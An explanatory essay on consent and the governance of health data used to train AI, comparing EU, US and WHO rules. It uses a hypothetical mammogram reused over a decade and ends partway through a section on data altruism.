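# Governing health data for AI when consent requirements change

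## Health data, AI training and the purpose of consent

Health data are information about a person's physical or mental health, such as diagnoses, test results, scans and prescriptions. Hospitals and clinics collect them mainly to treat people. Researchers and companies also want the data because AI systems that read scans or predict disease learn from large numbers of past cases. Using health data for a purpose other than the original one is usually called secondary use, and training an AI model on old care records is a typical example.

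Consent is the permission a person gives for a use of their data. A record can last for decades after a patient consents, and in that time the law may change, developers may think of uses that did not exist when the patient signed, and the patient may fall ill, recover or change their mind. Much of the governance of health data for AI involves deciding what an old permission, or the lack of one, still allows.

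Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio faces a class action over an app from the company Abridge that records and transcribes conversations with patients. The hospital allegedly let Abridge take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products, as Van Alstin reported in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (2026). In the same month, Weill Cornell Medicine, a medical school in New York, acknowledged improper use of patient information in radiology AI research, according to Stempniak's *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (2026).

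### What counts as health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the main data protection law in the European Union. Its opening chapter, *General provisions*, defines health data as personal data that relate to someone's physical or mental health and reveal something about their health status. This can include information about the care they receive. An explanatory note to the regulation, reproduced on activemind.legal, clarifies that health data can come from any source and that the risk of a disease counts as well as the disease.

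Ordinary data from which someone could infer a person's health are harder to classify. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered orders for pharmacy-only medicines placed through Amazon. It held that the customers' names, delivery addresses and order details were health data, even if the medicine needed no prescription or the customer might have been buying for somebody else. It was enough that someone could deduce something about a person's health from the data with some probability.

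Washington State took a different approach in its My Health My Data Act of 2023. The definitions in the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.010* cover information that a business derives from nonhealth data, by machine learning or any other means, to link a person with a health condition. They also cover precise location data that could reasonably indicate an attempt to get care. The Washington State Attorney General's Office explains in *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025) that a record of buying toilet paper is not health data, but a "pregnancy prediction score" that a retailer calculates from a customer's shopping is.

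The two approaches treat orders for non-prescription medicine differently. In the EU, an online order for a pharmacy-only product is health data as soon as the customer enters it. In Washington, it becomes health data only if the business draws a conclusion about the customer's health. Under Washington's rule, a shopping history can therefore be ordinary data for years and become health data when an AI model starts inferring the customer's health from it, even though nobody has collected any new facts about the customer.

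### How records become training data

Health data for AI come from electronic health records, social media, wearables and other connected devices, as Couture, Roy and colleagues found in *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health* (2025), a review of 243 articles. Developers usually have to prepare these data before using them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators, lists the preparatory steps in its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a version for public consultation.

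To prepare scans for training, staff might find the relevant images, extract them from the hospital's systems and filter out those that do not fit. They would then delete categories of data the project does not need and sort and label the rest, for instance by marking which images show a tumour. They may also replace names and patient numbers with a code and keep the key elsewhere, which pseudonymises the data. During training, software compares the model's prediction for each image with the label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Developers hold some records back to test the model.

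Developers may use the same scan more than once. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests on data from other institutions and from after the training period, and a developer may want the same images again for the next version of a model. Records can also contain information that nobody knowingly recorded. Zeng and colleagues cite a study in which models identified patients' race from chest X-rays, an ability that the developers had neither programmed nor expected, so radiographers could not have warned patients about it when taking the X-rays.

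### What consent is for

The duty to ask for consent began with experiments on people's bodies. The trial of Nazi doctors after the Second World War produced the Nuremberg Code, whose first principle is voluntary consent. The World Medical Association's 1964 Declaration of Helsinki set out the basic requirements for research. As amended, it requires researchers to tell people about a study's aims, methods, funding and risks, and about their right to refuse or leave. *Consent*, a chapter in a handbook edited by Laurie, Dove and colleagues (2021), traces this history and names the values behind consent, mainly autonomy, a person's right to make their own choices.

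In bioethics textbooks, the standard justification for informed consent is autonomy. Yet according to *Moving from ‘fully’ to ‘appropriately’ informed consent in genomics* (2022), there is no agreed account of what consent should achieve. The bioethicist Neal Dickert and colleagues distinguish seven functions of consent, which *Ethical issues in biomedical research using electronic health records* (2021) summarises. These functions include protecting people's welfare, letting them join only research that fits their values, and promoting public trust.

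Consent can protect patients from harm or respect their choices, and the difference matters more for data than for bodies. Using an archived scan cannot physically injure the patient, but it could expose her information or let someone use it against her. A review committee or a secure computer system may well prevent those harms better than her signature would. Respect for her choices is much harder to delegate, because even a committee that can judge whether a project is safe cannot know whether she would object to helping a particular company.

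*Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research* (2024) describes consent rules as partly an attempt to restore public confidence damaged by scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. In the focus groups behind *Patient consent preferences on sharing personal health information during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), one patient said that trust comes from asking permission. The patient also wanted to hear the results afterwards, and thought that for-profit companies would have to show evidence over time. A few focus groups cannot establish what most patients think, but this patient's comments suggest that asking once and never reporting back may build less trust than researchers hope.

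Consent also works less well in practice than in theory. Laurie and colleagues' handbook acknowledges that people often do not understand what they have agreed to, and that some do not recall agreeing at all. AI makes this worse because a patient who agrees to diabetes research may not foresee that her data could help train a commercial product for an unrelated condition. Zeng and colleagues conclude that consent alone is not enough for ethical data governance.

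### Ethical consent and consent as a legal basis

The word "consent" has two meanings in this field, and confusing them causes problems. In research ethics, consent is a person's agreement to take part in a study. In data protection law, it is one possible legal basis, or ground, for using personal data. The GDPR has six, as Christofidou, Arvanitis and colleagues note in *Data altruism and the “consent” question* (2025). The others include a task in the public interest and an organisation's legitimate interest. Using health data requires a further justification, which can be the person's explicit consent or a law that authorises the research.

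A university may therefore need a patient's agreement to join a study because ethical rules require it, while relying on the public interest as its legal basis for processing her data. Her agreement then serves as a safeguard. A signature on a study form also does not automatically meet the GDPR's standard for consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The EDPB accepts a single form for consent to the study and consent to data processing if the two requests are clearly distinguishable.

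Christofidou and colleagues discuss a "consent misconception", the belief that because consent is the preferred tool in ethics, it must also be the best legal basis. They also describe a habit of "consent or anonymise", in which researchers who cannot get consent think their only alternative is to remove all trace of identity. That can make some datasets, such as medical scans, useless. An organisation can just as easily make the opposite mistake and treat the ethical question as closed once it finds a lawful ground other than consent. Patients may still resent a lawful use that nobody told them about.

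The choice of legal basis also affects later research. If an organisation relied on consent and a new project goes beyond that consent, the EDPB expects the organisation to ask again or find another basis. If it relied on public or legitimate interest, it can often keep the same basis.

### Ways of asking, and of not asking

Christofidou and colleagues found 13 names for models of consent in the literature. The table covers the main ones, along with notification and waiver, which do not involve asking for permission.

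| Arrangement | What it covers | Who acts | When | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | One described study or use | The person agrees | Before that use | No |
| Broad consent | Future uses within a stated area and under stated oversight | The person agrees once | Usually at collection | No at the start; after a yes, the permission continues |
| Blanket consent | Any future use, without stated limits | The person agrees once | Usually at collection | No at the start; after a yes, the permission continues |
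| Tiered consent | Whichever options the person picks, such as university research but not commercial use | The person chooses from a list | Usually at collection | No to every option left blank |
| Dynamic consent | Uses the person accepts in a digital system that shows new ones | The person, repeatedly | At the start and as new uses arise | Earlier choices stand; no to a new use that needs a fresh answer |
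| Opt-out | Uses within the rule, unless the person objects | The person, but only to object | Before the use, or later if the rule allows | Yes |
| Notification | Information about a use that rests on other grounds | The organisation using or holding the data | Before or after the use | Nothing; the use does not depend on a reply |
| Waiver of consent | A use without asking the person | An authorised body, often a research ethics committee | Before the use | Nothing; nobody has asked |

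The difference between broad and blanket consent matters legally. The EDPB considers a form that mentions only "scientific research" too vague to count as consent under the GDPR, but it accepts that a field such as cancer research can be specific enough if the organisation adds safeguards. People who give broad consent still do not choose individual studies. Laurie and colleagues' handbook says they are really agreeing that others will govern the research.

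"Dynamic consent" is a looser term than the table suggests. Zeng and colleagues use it to mean a digital platform, while the EDPB uses it for any arrangement in which researchers ask for consent separately for each new project.

Waiving consent requires a justification, and the accepted grounds vary between countries. The common grounds in Laurie and colleagues' handbook are a serious threat to public health, low or negligible risk, data that do not reasonably identify the person, and an overriding public interest where asking for consent is impracticable.

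Actual schemes often combine several rows of the table. In one example from the EDPB, a network of university hospitals obtains broad consent that covers new treatment data for five years. An ethics committee reviews each project, which is also announced on a website and in a newsletter. If the hospitals add a medical field that the original consent did not cover, they ask patients for consent again.

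### Three kinds of change

All these arrangements have to handle changes in the rules, the use of the data and the person it describes. A hypothetical case shows how these changes accumulate. In 2016 a hospital in an EU country takes a woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray) as part of her care. In 2021 a university team reuses the image in a study. In 2026 a company wants to use it to train a model that it intends to sell.

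The rules governing this mammogram have changed more than once. The hospital took it under an older law, and the university studied it under the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016 and which took effect in 2018. The European Health Data Space Regulation, a law on access to health records, entered into force in March 2025 and applies in stages from March 2027, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025). EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025) lists training and testing algorithms among the permitted secondary uses. The company made its request after the new law entered into force but before it applies.

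The use has changed twice, from care to research and from research to a commercial product, and the second change is the more doubtful. Under the GDPR, reuse for scientific research counts as compatible with the original purpose, although the organisation still needs a legal basis. To decide whether a project like the company's is scientific research, the EDPB looks at six factors, including a systematic method, ethical standards, independence and results that others can check. A project run for profit can still qualify. In the EDPB's examples, a drug company's clinical trial counts as scientific research, but a retailer's analysis of its customers for marketing does not. Training a product for sale could count or not, depending on how the project is run.

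The woman herself is ten years older. She may have had breast cancer since, and feel more strongly for or against the research. She may have been glad to help a university but dislike the idea of helping a company. She may have developed dementia, in which case the EDPB advises against relying on her consent if the illness severely affects her capacity to give it. People whose data entered research in childhood, by contrast, become able to decide for themselves as they grow up. Laurie and colleagues' handbook describes going back to people periodically as ethically appropriate but logistically demanding.

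The hospital can use published laws and its own files to find out when the rules and the use changed. Her medical record might show a new diagnosis if she still goes there for treatment, but someone would have to ask her what she now thinks about the mammogram.

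## What the World Health Organization recommends

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, has published three documents that bear on whether anyone should ask the woman about her mammogram: general guidance on AI for health (2021), guidance on large multimodal models (January 2024), and *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), a report on ethics review. None is binding, but documents like these can influence binding rules because most countries have written international standards of research ethics into their laws or regulations.

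### Consent in the 2021 guidance

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, also published the 2021 guidance as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). WHO sets out six principles in it, starting with the protection of autonomy. Most of that principle concerns keeping people in full control of medical decisions, even when they use AI. It also includes duties to protect privacy and to obtain informed, valid consent, backed by data protection laws that governments enforce.

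WHO says that for consent to be valid, nobody should lose essential services by refusing, and neither governments nor companies should offer extra inducements to people who agree. This matters in hospitals, where patients may suspect that their treatment depends on signing a consent form. WHO also worries that if people could sell their health data, wealthy people could afford to keep theirs private, while people in poverty might feel compelled to sell.

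WHO also warns about "function creep", in which an organisation collects data for one purpose and then uses it for others. Singapore's government had promised that police would not get data from TraceTogether, its COVID-19 contact-tracing app. In early 2021 it admitted that criminal investigators could obtain the data, and it then introduced legislation to limit this to serious crimes such as murder and terrorism, as ITU's edition recounts. People who had installed the app because of that promise had no say in either step.

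In Section 9.1 of the guidance, on "evolving approaches to consent", WHO raises the concern that ordinary informed consent, confidentiality and de-identification may no longer protect people well enough and may also hinder useful research. Whatever the approach, people should first be told which data an organisation will use and how, and what happens if they refuse. Besides dynamic and broad consent, WHO describes electronic consent, which uses simple online forms that may include illustrations, and a waiver of consent in the public interest, under conditions that a government would set.

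WHO does not rank these options or match them to kinds of data. Its discussion of broad consent comes closest to a rule about changed uses. Some non-profit stores of samples and health data name their industry partners when people enrol, and ask for explicit consent to future research. A company that was not part of the original consent cannot simply join later. WHO seems unsure how much protection the accompanying review provides. A committee at one such store, run by the University of Michigan, rejected only six of 70 projects in two years, all six because the original consent was inadequate.

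### The public-interest argument for waiving consent

The argument for a waiver in ITU's edition starts from data protection laws, which already allow some uses without consent if they are strictly necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. A government might therefore have a duty to share health data when this would benefit the wider public. On this view, the data are a public good that can be "conscripted for publicly minded uses", a phrase WHO quotes from another work.

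WHO gives the example of a data use that has clear public health benefits but is impossible because too many people have opted out. Anyone who wants to use data without asking for consent would have to show that the lack of consent prevents a benefit. The use would then be justified if the risk is low and the benefit is widely shared and outweighs the violation of privacy.

In this example, the case for overriding opt-outs gets stronger as more people opt out, because it becomes easier to show that their refusals are blocking something useful. People who were told they could opt out might reasonably feel deceived if a government used the number of refusals as a reason to ignore them.

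WHO also warns that weighing benefits against risks could lead to sharing without consent every time, since someone can always judge that a new drug or better disease surveillance outweighs a "low risk" to privacy. It adds that governments and companies may define the public interest in ways that have little to do with patients' needs. If the data go to a company, patients may get nothing in return because the resulting product is unavailable or too expensive. WHO calls it questionable to take patients' data without consent for a company's use, whatever the product, and notes that academic and non-profit institutions had shared patients' data with companies without telling them.

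These objections are fairly serious, and the guidance does not fully answer them. Putting the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the data would help only if an independent body judged the proof, and WHO names none in this passage. In its discussion of data protection, WHO also states that from a human rights perspective people should always control their personal data, which seems to leave no room for a waiver. WHO mentions a Japanese law and an EU proposal on "data altruism" as other ways to handle the conflict, but it also has doubts about the EU proposal.

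WHO ends the section with five recommendations on data:

1. Governments should have clear data protection laws that cover health data and include a right to meaningful informed consent.
2. They should set up independent data protection authorities with enough power and money to enforce those laws.
3. They should require organisations that want health data to be open about the scope of the intended use.
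4. Communities should have support in overseeing their data, for example through data collectives or Indigenous data sovereignty.
5. Data hubs, which pool health data for others to use, should meet the highest standards of informed consent, be open about their agreements with companies and make sure that the public benefits as widely as possible.

None of the five mentions a waiver. The third would make it easier to notice when a use goes beyond what an organisation announced, but WHO does not say what should happen then.

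### Conversations with large multimodal models

Large multimodal models are AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that can handle several kinds of data, including text and images. WHO's 2024 guidance on these models draws attention to the health data that people supply when they use them. WHO's 2026 report, which draws on that guidance, explains that companies may use what people type to improve their models, possibly without a legal basis. A model could also reveal one person's identifiable medical information to another user. One model mistakenly showed people other users' chat histories, though not the substance of their conversations.

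Years passed between the woman's mammogram and the company's request. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may get advice and supply training data in the same conversation, with no hospital or ethics committee involved. In practice, the user's choice then depends on the company's terms and settings, and on whether the user has read them.

WHO's concerns about training data go beyond consent. Most medical research that these models learn from comes from high-income countries, and most of the models work well only in English. Workers who label data or filter out disturbing material often earn low wages and can suffer psychological distress. In 2026, WHO also suggested that adapting a large multimodal model for local use could count as research. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own patients' notes might therefore need ethical oversight without realising it.

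### When the 2026 report calls for consent

WHO published the report on ethics review in July 2026, mainly for research ethics committees and researchers. In one of its examples, which resembles the mammogram case, a team trains a model on a large set of old mammograms and tests it on another set without meeting any patients. Whether anyone reviews such a project depends on the country. For instance, US federal rules on research with people do not cover studies of de-identified health records, while Indian guidelines require ethics review for the secondary use of medical records.

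According to WHO, any use or reuse of identifiable health data requires the person's meaningful informed consent. It allows exceptions for studies under a public health mandate, such as disease surveillance, and for serious and immediate threats that cannot be addressed with anonymous data. But most AI studies in this field use anonymised data. For these, WHO says the need for consent depends on the purpose of the study, who is doing it and where the data came from.

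For newly collected data, WHO relies on the 2016 ethical guidelines that the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) prepared in collaboration with WHO. Guideline 12 requires researchers who collect data for research to obtain either specific consent to a particular use or broad consent to unspecified future uses. WHO doubts that this always works, because asking everyone may be difficult in a large study at many sites, and consent may mean little if patients believe they will lose access to care by refusing.

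WHO suggests that online research could fulfil the functions of consent in other ways. Researchers could announce that they are collecting data and let people opt out (CIOMS sets conditions for this in Guideline 22). They could also use a digital platform where people manage the sharing of data from their health apps and wearables. Researchers would still ask for permission through the platform, whereas an announcement serves only some of the functions of consent that Dickert and colleagues distinguish. It can inform people, but those who never see it have not made a choice.

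### When researchers can reuse old data without asking

The woman's mammogram belongs to WHO's category of previously collected data. Under CIOMS Guideline 12, as WHO quotes it, a research ethics committee may consider waiving individual consent for stored data if nobody obtained consent to their future use and the research meets all of these conditions:

- It would not be feasible or practicable without the waiver.
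- It has important social value.
- It poses no more than minimal risk to the participants or to the group they belong to.

WHO says this standard should apply to AI research. It adds that since CIOMS published the guideline, researchers have gained countless ways of using health data that nobody could foresee when the data were collected.

The feasibility condition does little to restrict AI projects. WHO expects that asking everyone for consent will usually be unfeasible because the datasets are so large. A project that uses a million people's scans meets this condition more easily than one that uses a hundred, although it affects far more people. In practice, the decision to waive consent depends mostly on the other two conditions.

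Social value is hard to judge when a company wants to sell the result. WHO observes that commercial research may respond more to shareholders than to the public interest, and it wants committees to consider who will benefit. Elsewhere in the report, it says that sharing data for commercial reuse without informed consent "must be avoided", even if the data are anonymised. That would seem to rule out the company's request for the mammogram unless the woman had agreed to such a use. But the CIOMS conditions do not exclude commercial reuse without consent, and WHO does not explain how a committee should reconcile the two.

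WHO gives reasons why committees will struggle to apply the condition on risk, although it looks stricter. The chance that hackers will steal the data or that someone will re-identify it is hard to estimate. Researchers may also test new hypotheses after approval without submitting the changes to the committee. For example, a committee could correctly find that a study of tumours on mammograms poses minimal risk, but the team could later use the same images to predict something more sensitive.

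The condition also covers groups, which matters because anonymising data does not prevent harm to a group. Researchers might find that people with a genetic variant are more likely to become ill, and an insurer could use that finding to raise their premiums or refuse to cover them. This could affect people whose records were never in the dataset, so consenting or refusing would have made no difference for them.

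Even when consent is waived, WHO suggests that researchers could inform people "regularly but not too often" about the studies that use their data, and let them opt out of a particular study or all future research. It offers this as a way to meet moral requirements, which may be stricter than the law. The wording is sensible but vague. WHO gives no interval, so a patient whose scans appear in forty studies a year might get forty emails or a single annual summary.

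The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with WHO's advice that third parties should get only coded or anonymised data. With coded data, the hospital can use its key to contact patients on the researchers' behalf, but if the data are truly anonymised, nobody can tell whose scans are in a study or remove those of someone who objects. WHO notes that under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, which covers health databases, people who provide identifiable data must be told that after anonymisation they may be unable to find out what happens to their data or to withdraw consent.

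### Posts on social media

Researchers can use social media posts to study depression or attitudes to vaccination, though people rarely think of their posts as health data. WHO says researchers should obtain specific consent when study participants supply their social media data directly. This is stricter than the opt-out that CIOMS recommends. WHO argues that online tools have made it easier to ask for consent.

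Private groups, whose members reasonably expect privacy, should be able to refuse research. If a group agrees, its members should still have a real chance to opt out. For public posts, CIOMS asks researchers at least to get the website owner's permission, post a notice of their research and follow the site's terms. It requires neither consent nor an opt-out. WHO suggests that platforms could tell users clearly about possible research and set up independent committees to review requests for data.

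Users may inadvertently give broad consent to research when they accept a site's terms, and WHO reports disagreement about whether that is enough for health research. It discusses a study by Facebook and Cornell University that manipulated users' news feeds to see how this affected their emotions, for example whether people would express more sadness if they saw fewer positive posts. Cornell's ethics committee did not review the experiment because Facebook had already run it and collected the data. The study did not use AI, but a team that trains a model on somebody else's dataset could avoid review for the same reason.

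### Combining datasets

WHO is most specific about combining datasets. It wants an oversight body to make researchers justify the scientific value of the combination and document the risk of re-identification. Linking scans with prescriptions or social media posts may improve a model, but it may also make it possible to identify people who were anonymous in each separate dataset. It can also conflict with the legal duty to limit data to what a purpose requires.

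If there is such a risk, researchers should seek specific consent for new data. For existing data, they should contact the people concerned and let them opt out. Not replying therefore counts as refusal for new data but as acceptance for existing data. Yet people are less likely to receive or understand a letter about a scan from ten years ago than a question about one from last week.

WHO recognises that contacting people may be difficult because they may have moved, died or forgotten about the data. It concludes that researchers should not use data with a "clear risk" of re-identification. It is unclear whether this applies whenever such a risk exists or only when researchers cannot reach people. WHO also sets no threshold for a clear risk and acknowledges that ethics committees may be unable to judge whether someone could re-identify a dataset. A New Zealand case it describes, involving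 supposedly de-identified chest X-rays, shows that re-identification can happen after a committee has approved the original project.

WHO reports differing views on whether developers need people's consent before using their records to create synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. The artificial records do not exactly copy anyone's, but developers have to train the model that produces them on real patients' records, and someone may still be able to re-identify those patients. WHO says researchers should use synthetic data to strengthen privacy, not to escape oversight.

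### How the guidance handles the three kinds of change

The table applies the 2021 guidance and the 2026 report to changes in the rules, the use and the person.

| Change | What triggers a new decision | Who acts | What happens to existing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the rules | No definite event; an oversight body may choose to re-examine how the data were collected | The oversight body | No set outcome |
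| In the use | A new research purpose that existing consent does not cover, or a combination of datasets that makes people identifiable | Researchers apply or contact people; a research ethics committee or other body decides | Use under a waiver, use unless the person opts out, or no use |
| In the person | No definite event; the person may respond to a notice or change their settings | The person | Exclusion from chosen studies or all future research |

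WHO says little about what should happen when consent requirements change. It does allow for an oversight body to ask later what safeguards applied when the data was collected, and whether the people concerned knew. It says the body "should not hesitate" to challenge practices that may have been legal but fall short ethically. This gives a committee grounds to reconsider the mammogram from 2016, but WHO does not say whether the hospital should contact the woman, keep using the image under the old terms or withdraw it.

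Changes in how data are used get much more attention, but someone has to notice them. Ethics committees normally review a project before it starts, while new uses of a large dataset often emerge later. Continuing review is supposed to catch these uses, but committees often neglect it for lack of resources, and many of their members are volunteers. WHO wants other bodies, such as data access committees, to share the work. Even so, much depends on researchers reporting changes to their own projects, even though doing so could delay them.

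The guidance is weakest on changes in the person. Dynamic consent and regular notices would help the woman if she had changed her mind, provided she read the messages, but would not help much if she had developed dementia. In the 2021 guidance (ITU's edition), WHO raises concerns about children's privacy and their autonomy in choices about their health care, but its approaches to consent do not include asking again when a child grows up.

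Using data from dead people raises similar questions. WHO describes a project that planned to use DNA samples and facial scans from 400 dead people to build a model that reconstructs a face from DNA. The ethics committee asked whether there were ethical or legal barriers to using the material, and whether anyone planned to commercialise the technology. WHO does not answer these questions.

WHO also says little about how an objection affects work that researchers have already done. It cites a Council of Europe recommendation that researchers should destroy or anonymise the data of someone who withdraws from a project, and tell that person what they have done. The passage WHO quotes does not mention models already trained on that data.

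### Should WHO's guidance be firmer?

Privacy International, a campaign group that had reviewed the 2021 guidance at WHO's request, called it very thorough in *Our analysis of the WHO report on Ethics and Governance*. But the group argued that ethical guidance cannot replace adequate laws and effective enforcement, and that its effect would depend on whether governments and health services were willing to follow it. The group did not discuss consent in particular, but its criticism applies there too. Researchers who combine two datasets without contacting anyone have ignored WHO's advice, but a patient who objects needs some other rule to rely on.

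Privacy International also complained that WHO had not challenged the assumption that AI would make health care more efficient, for which it saw little evidence in 2021. The assumption matters for the public-interest waiver because overestimating a project's benefits makes it easier to justify using data without consent. The group wanted a human rights impact assessment for every use of AI in health care. Such an assessment could at least require an organisation to state the expected benefits before claiming that they outweigh privacy.

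WHO would probably agree with much of this. Its first two recommendations in 2021 were for data protection laws and authorities that can enforce them, but WHO cannot pass those laws itself. Its member states can set priorities through the World Health Assembly, its governing body. In 2018 they unanimously called on WHO to prepare a global strategy on digital health, according to ITU's edition. Even with a strategy, each country still decides when a hospital must ask a patient for consent again.

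In the 2026 report, WHO declines, for good reasons, to prescribe which AI projects ethics committees should review. Countries have different laws and review systems, and AI is changing quickly. Committees already lack time and expertise, so a requirement to review every AI project could overwhelm them. WHO offers a possible approach based on the EU's AI Act, in which committees would scrutinise high-risk research and others might handle the rest through a faster process.

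WHO (2026) called the report's contents recommendations when it announced the report in September, but in the report itself it used the more cautious terms "considerations" and "merely a starting point". The closing list of considerations mentions informed consent only once, in an item for data spaces and hubs. The list omits the advice to send regular notices and to contact people before combining risky datasets, so a committee that reads only the list would miss both.

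Even non-binding guidance can state clearly when someone has to ask for consent again, so flexibility does not fully explain these gaps. The Indian Council of Medical Research stated this clearly in its 2023 AI guidelines, which it wrote because India had no regulatory framework for AI. According to WHO, the council requires additional consent before anyone shares patients' data, unless that consent was obtained earlier. The request must explain what the data are, how widely they will be shared and what harm could result. A hospital may find this expensive or impractical, but it knows what the council expects.

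WHO wants CIOMS and the World Medical Association, which write international ethical standards, to revise their guidelines for AI research and to do so more often. The association has just begun revising the Declaration of Taipei, which was last updated in 2016 and contains little about research with anonymised data.

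## How laws change consent requirements

A legislature can replace consent with another legal basis, such as the public interest, so that hospitals no longer need patients' permission for some uses of their data. It can also keep consent but change how much one permission covers. For example, it can widen the scope by accepting consent to "cancer research" in general, or narrow it by requiring a separate agreement for each use.

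Lawmakers can change when consent is needed without changing the consent rules themselves. If a country allows scientific research without consent, a broader definition of research lets more companies use health data without consent. A narrower definition of personal data has a similar effect, because nobody needs consent for data that fall outside it.

A legislature can also add a duty to notify. Under the GDPR, an organisation that collected data from someone must tell them before it reuses the data for a new purpose. The EDPB wants this notice to arrive early enough for people to consider the effects and exercise their rights. An organisation that received the data from somebody else may not have to notify people individually if this would take disproportionate effort, for instance because the data are more than ten years old, an age the woman's 2016 mammogram is just reaching.

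### What happens to data already held

Lawmakers also have to decide how a new law treats data that hospitals collected under the old rules. They can keep the old terms for that data, apply the new rule to every new use of it, or apply the new rule to everything an organisation holds. The table applies these options to the mammogram, first under a law that adds a consent requirement for commercial AI training and then under a law that removes one.

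| Transition rule | If the new law is stricter | If the new law is looser |
|---|---|---|
| Old terms continue | The company can use the image if the terms from 2016 allowed it | The company still needs whatever permission the old terms required, although it could use a new patient's scan without asking |
| New rule governs every new use | The university's 2021 study stands, but the company needs the woman's consent | The company does not need her consent |
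| New rule governs the whole holding | The hospital and the university must check every image they hold; without valid permission, they need re-consent, a waiver or deletion | Both can keep and reuse the image under the new law, whatever the old terms were |

Continuing to apply the old terms respects what patients agreed to, but someone has to find out what those terms were, and a hospital with twenty years of scans may have used a dozen versions of its consent forms. *From concept to approval* (Van Goethem, Van der Heyden et al., 2025) describes a Belgian project to link DNA data with cancer records and official statistics. The participants had given blood in a 2018 health survey and signed a consent form for DNA analysis. Even so, the team had to work out which parts of the new project the existing approvals covered, and reported that unclear and varying interpretations of the rules took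 up significant time.

Applying the new rule to each new use avoids much of this work, but it requires a definition of "new". The company's request for the mammogram is clearly a new use. If the company trains a second version of its model on the same images two years later, it could argue that it is continuing the first project.

When the law becomes stricter, the most demanding option is to apply it to all the data an organisation holds, including data collected before the change. The EU did this with the GDPR. Organisations had two years, until May 2018, to bring their existing use of data into line, and an older consent remained valid only if it met the new standard. Deletion can also be complicated because hospitals usually have a legal duty to keep medical records for some years. A hospital might therefore have to delete the research copy of the mammogram while keeping the original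 in the woman's file.

Legislation can settle what happens when consent rules change, and can respond to new uses of data, although often years after those uses appear. It is poorly suited to changes in the person whose data is used. A law can give people a right to object, but they have to use it. If someone develops dementia, national law may let a relative or guardian consent for them, as the European Data Protection Board notes, but the relative or guardian may not know what they would have wanted.

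### Broad consent under the US Common Rule

The Common Rule is the set of US federal regulations on research with people. It applies mainly to studies that federal agencies fund or conduct. A revision that took effect in 2018 introduced broad consent as a formal option for storing identifiable data or samples and using them in later research.

A broad consent form must describe the types of research allowed, the data researchers may use and the kinds of institutions that may receive the data. It must also say how long the data may be stored and used, and this period can be indefinite. Unless researchers plan to tell people about each study, the form must warn them that they will not hear the details and that they might have refused some of the studies if asked.

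The revision attached a condition to broad consent that discourages hospitals from using it. If someone refuses broad consent, an ethics committee cannot later waive consent for research on that person's identifiable data. A hospital that offers broad consent therefore has to record every refusal and make sure no future project overrides it, while one that never asks can still seek a waiver for research on any patient's data.

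The condition makes sense for patients, since asking them would achieve little if a committee could ignore the answer. But it gives hospitals a reason not to ask, and many US institutions have decided not to offer broad consent. They also have an easier route, because the same revision exempted much secondary research on identifiable records if HIPAA, the US health privacy law, already governs the use. HIPAA itself requires the patient's authorisation, but a committee can waive that requirement.

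The transition rule depended mainly on when a study was approved, rather than when its data were collected. Studies approved before 21 January 2019 could stay under the old rule, although institutions could choose to move them to the revised one. A new study of identifiable scans from 2016 would normally fall under the revised rule.

### Two justifications under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, using health data requires both a legal basis listed in Article 6 and an exception to Article 9, which otherwise prohibits the use of health data and other sensitive categories of data.

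In the mammogram case, the company might rely on its legitimate interest under Article 6, which must be weighed against the woman's rights. The EDPB says genuine scientific research carries significant weight in that balance, even if it is commercial. A public hospital cannot rely on legitimate interest for its official tasks and would normally need a law that gives it a task in the public interest. Private organisations can also rely on the public interest if such a law covers them.

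Article 9 is harder to satisfy. Without the woman's explicit consent, the company would usually need an EU or national law that permits the use and includes safeguards. The EDPB lists laws intended for this purpose in countries including Denmark, Finland, France and Germany, but has not checked whether they meet the GDPR's standards. It also names a provision of the European Health Data Space Regulation. Countries can add conditions for health and genetic data, so whether the company needs the woman's consent may depend on the country where she had her mammogram.

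An organisation that relies on consent has to decide how broad that consent can be. Recital 33, an explanatory note to the GDPR, states that researchers often cannot fully specify their purposes when they collect data. Some scholars take this as support for a relaxed approach to consent, but Christofidou and colleagues found that European regulators have read it much more strictly.

In its 2026 guidelines, the EDPB sets out what an organisation should do if it uses broad consent:

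1. Define the future research as clearly as possible, either by field or by expected outcome, such as genetic research to find better treatments.
2. Add safeguards, which might include an oversight body or an independent trustee that controls access to the data.
3. Before each project, check that it falls within the consent and within people's reasonable expectations, if possible by consulting groups that represent them.
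4. Publish details of each project, so that people can decide whether to withdraw.
5. Ask for separate consent if a project falls outside these limits.

The check on expectations could matter most for AI. If the woman had consented to cancer research in 2016, a model that finds tumours would fall within that field, but one that uses her mammogram to predict heart disease probably would not. Even the tumour model could exceed her reasonable expectations if a company planned to sell it and the form mentioned only universities. However, the organisation that wants to run the project does this check itself unless it has set up an oversight body.

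The guidelines are not final. The public consultation closed on 25 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026).

### Data altruism

The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 also created a way for people to donate data. It defines data altruism as voluntarily sharing data for aims of general interest, such as medical research, with no reward beyond compensation for the costs of sharing. Organisations that collect such donations can register and use an official label.

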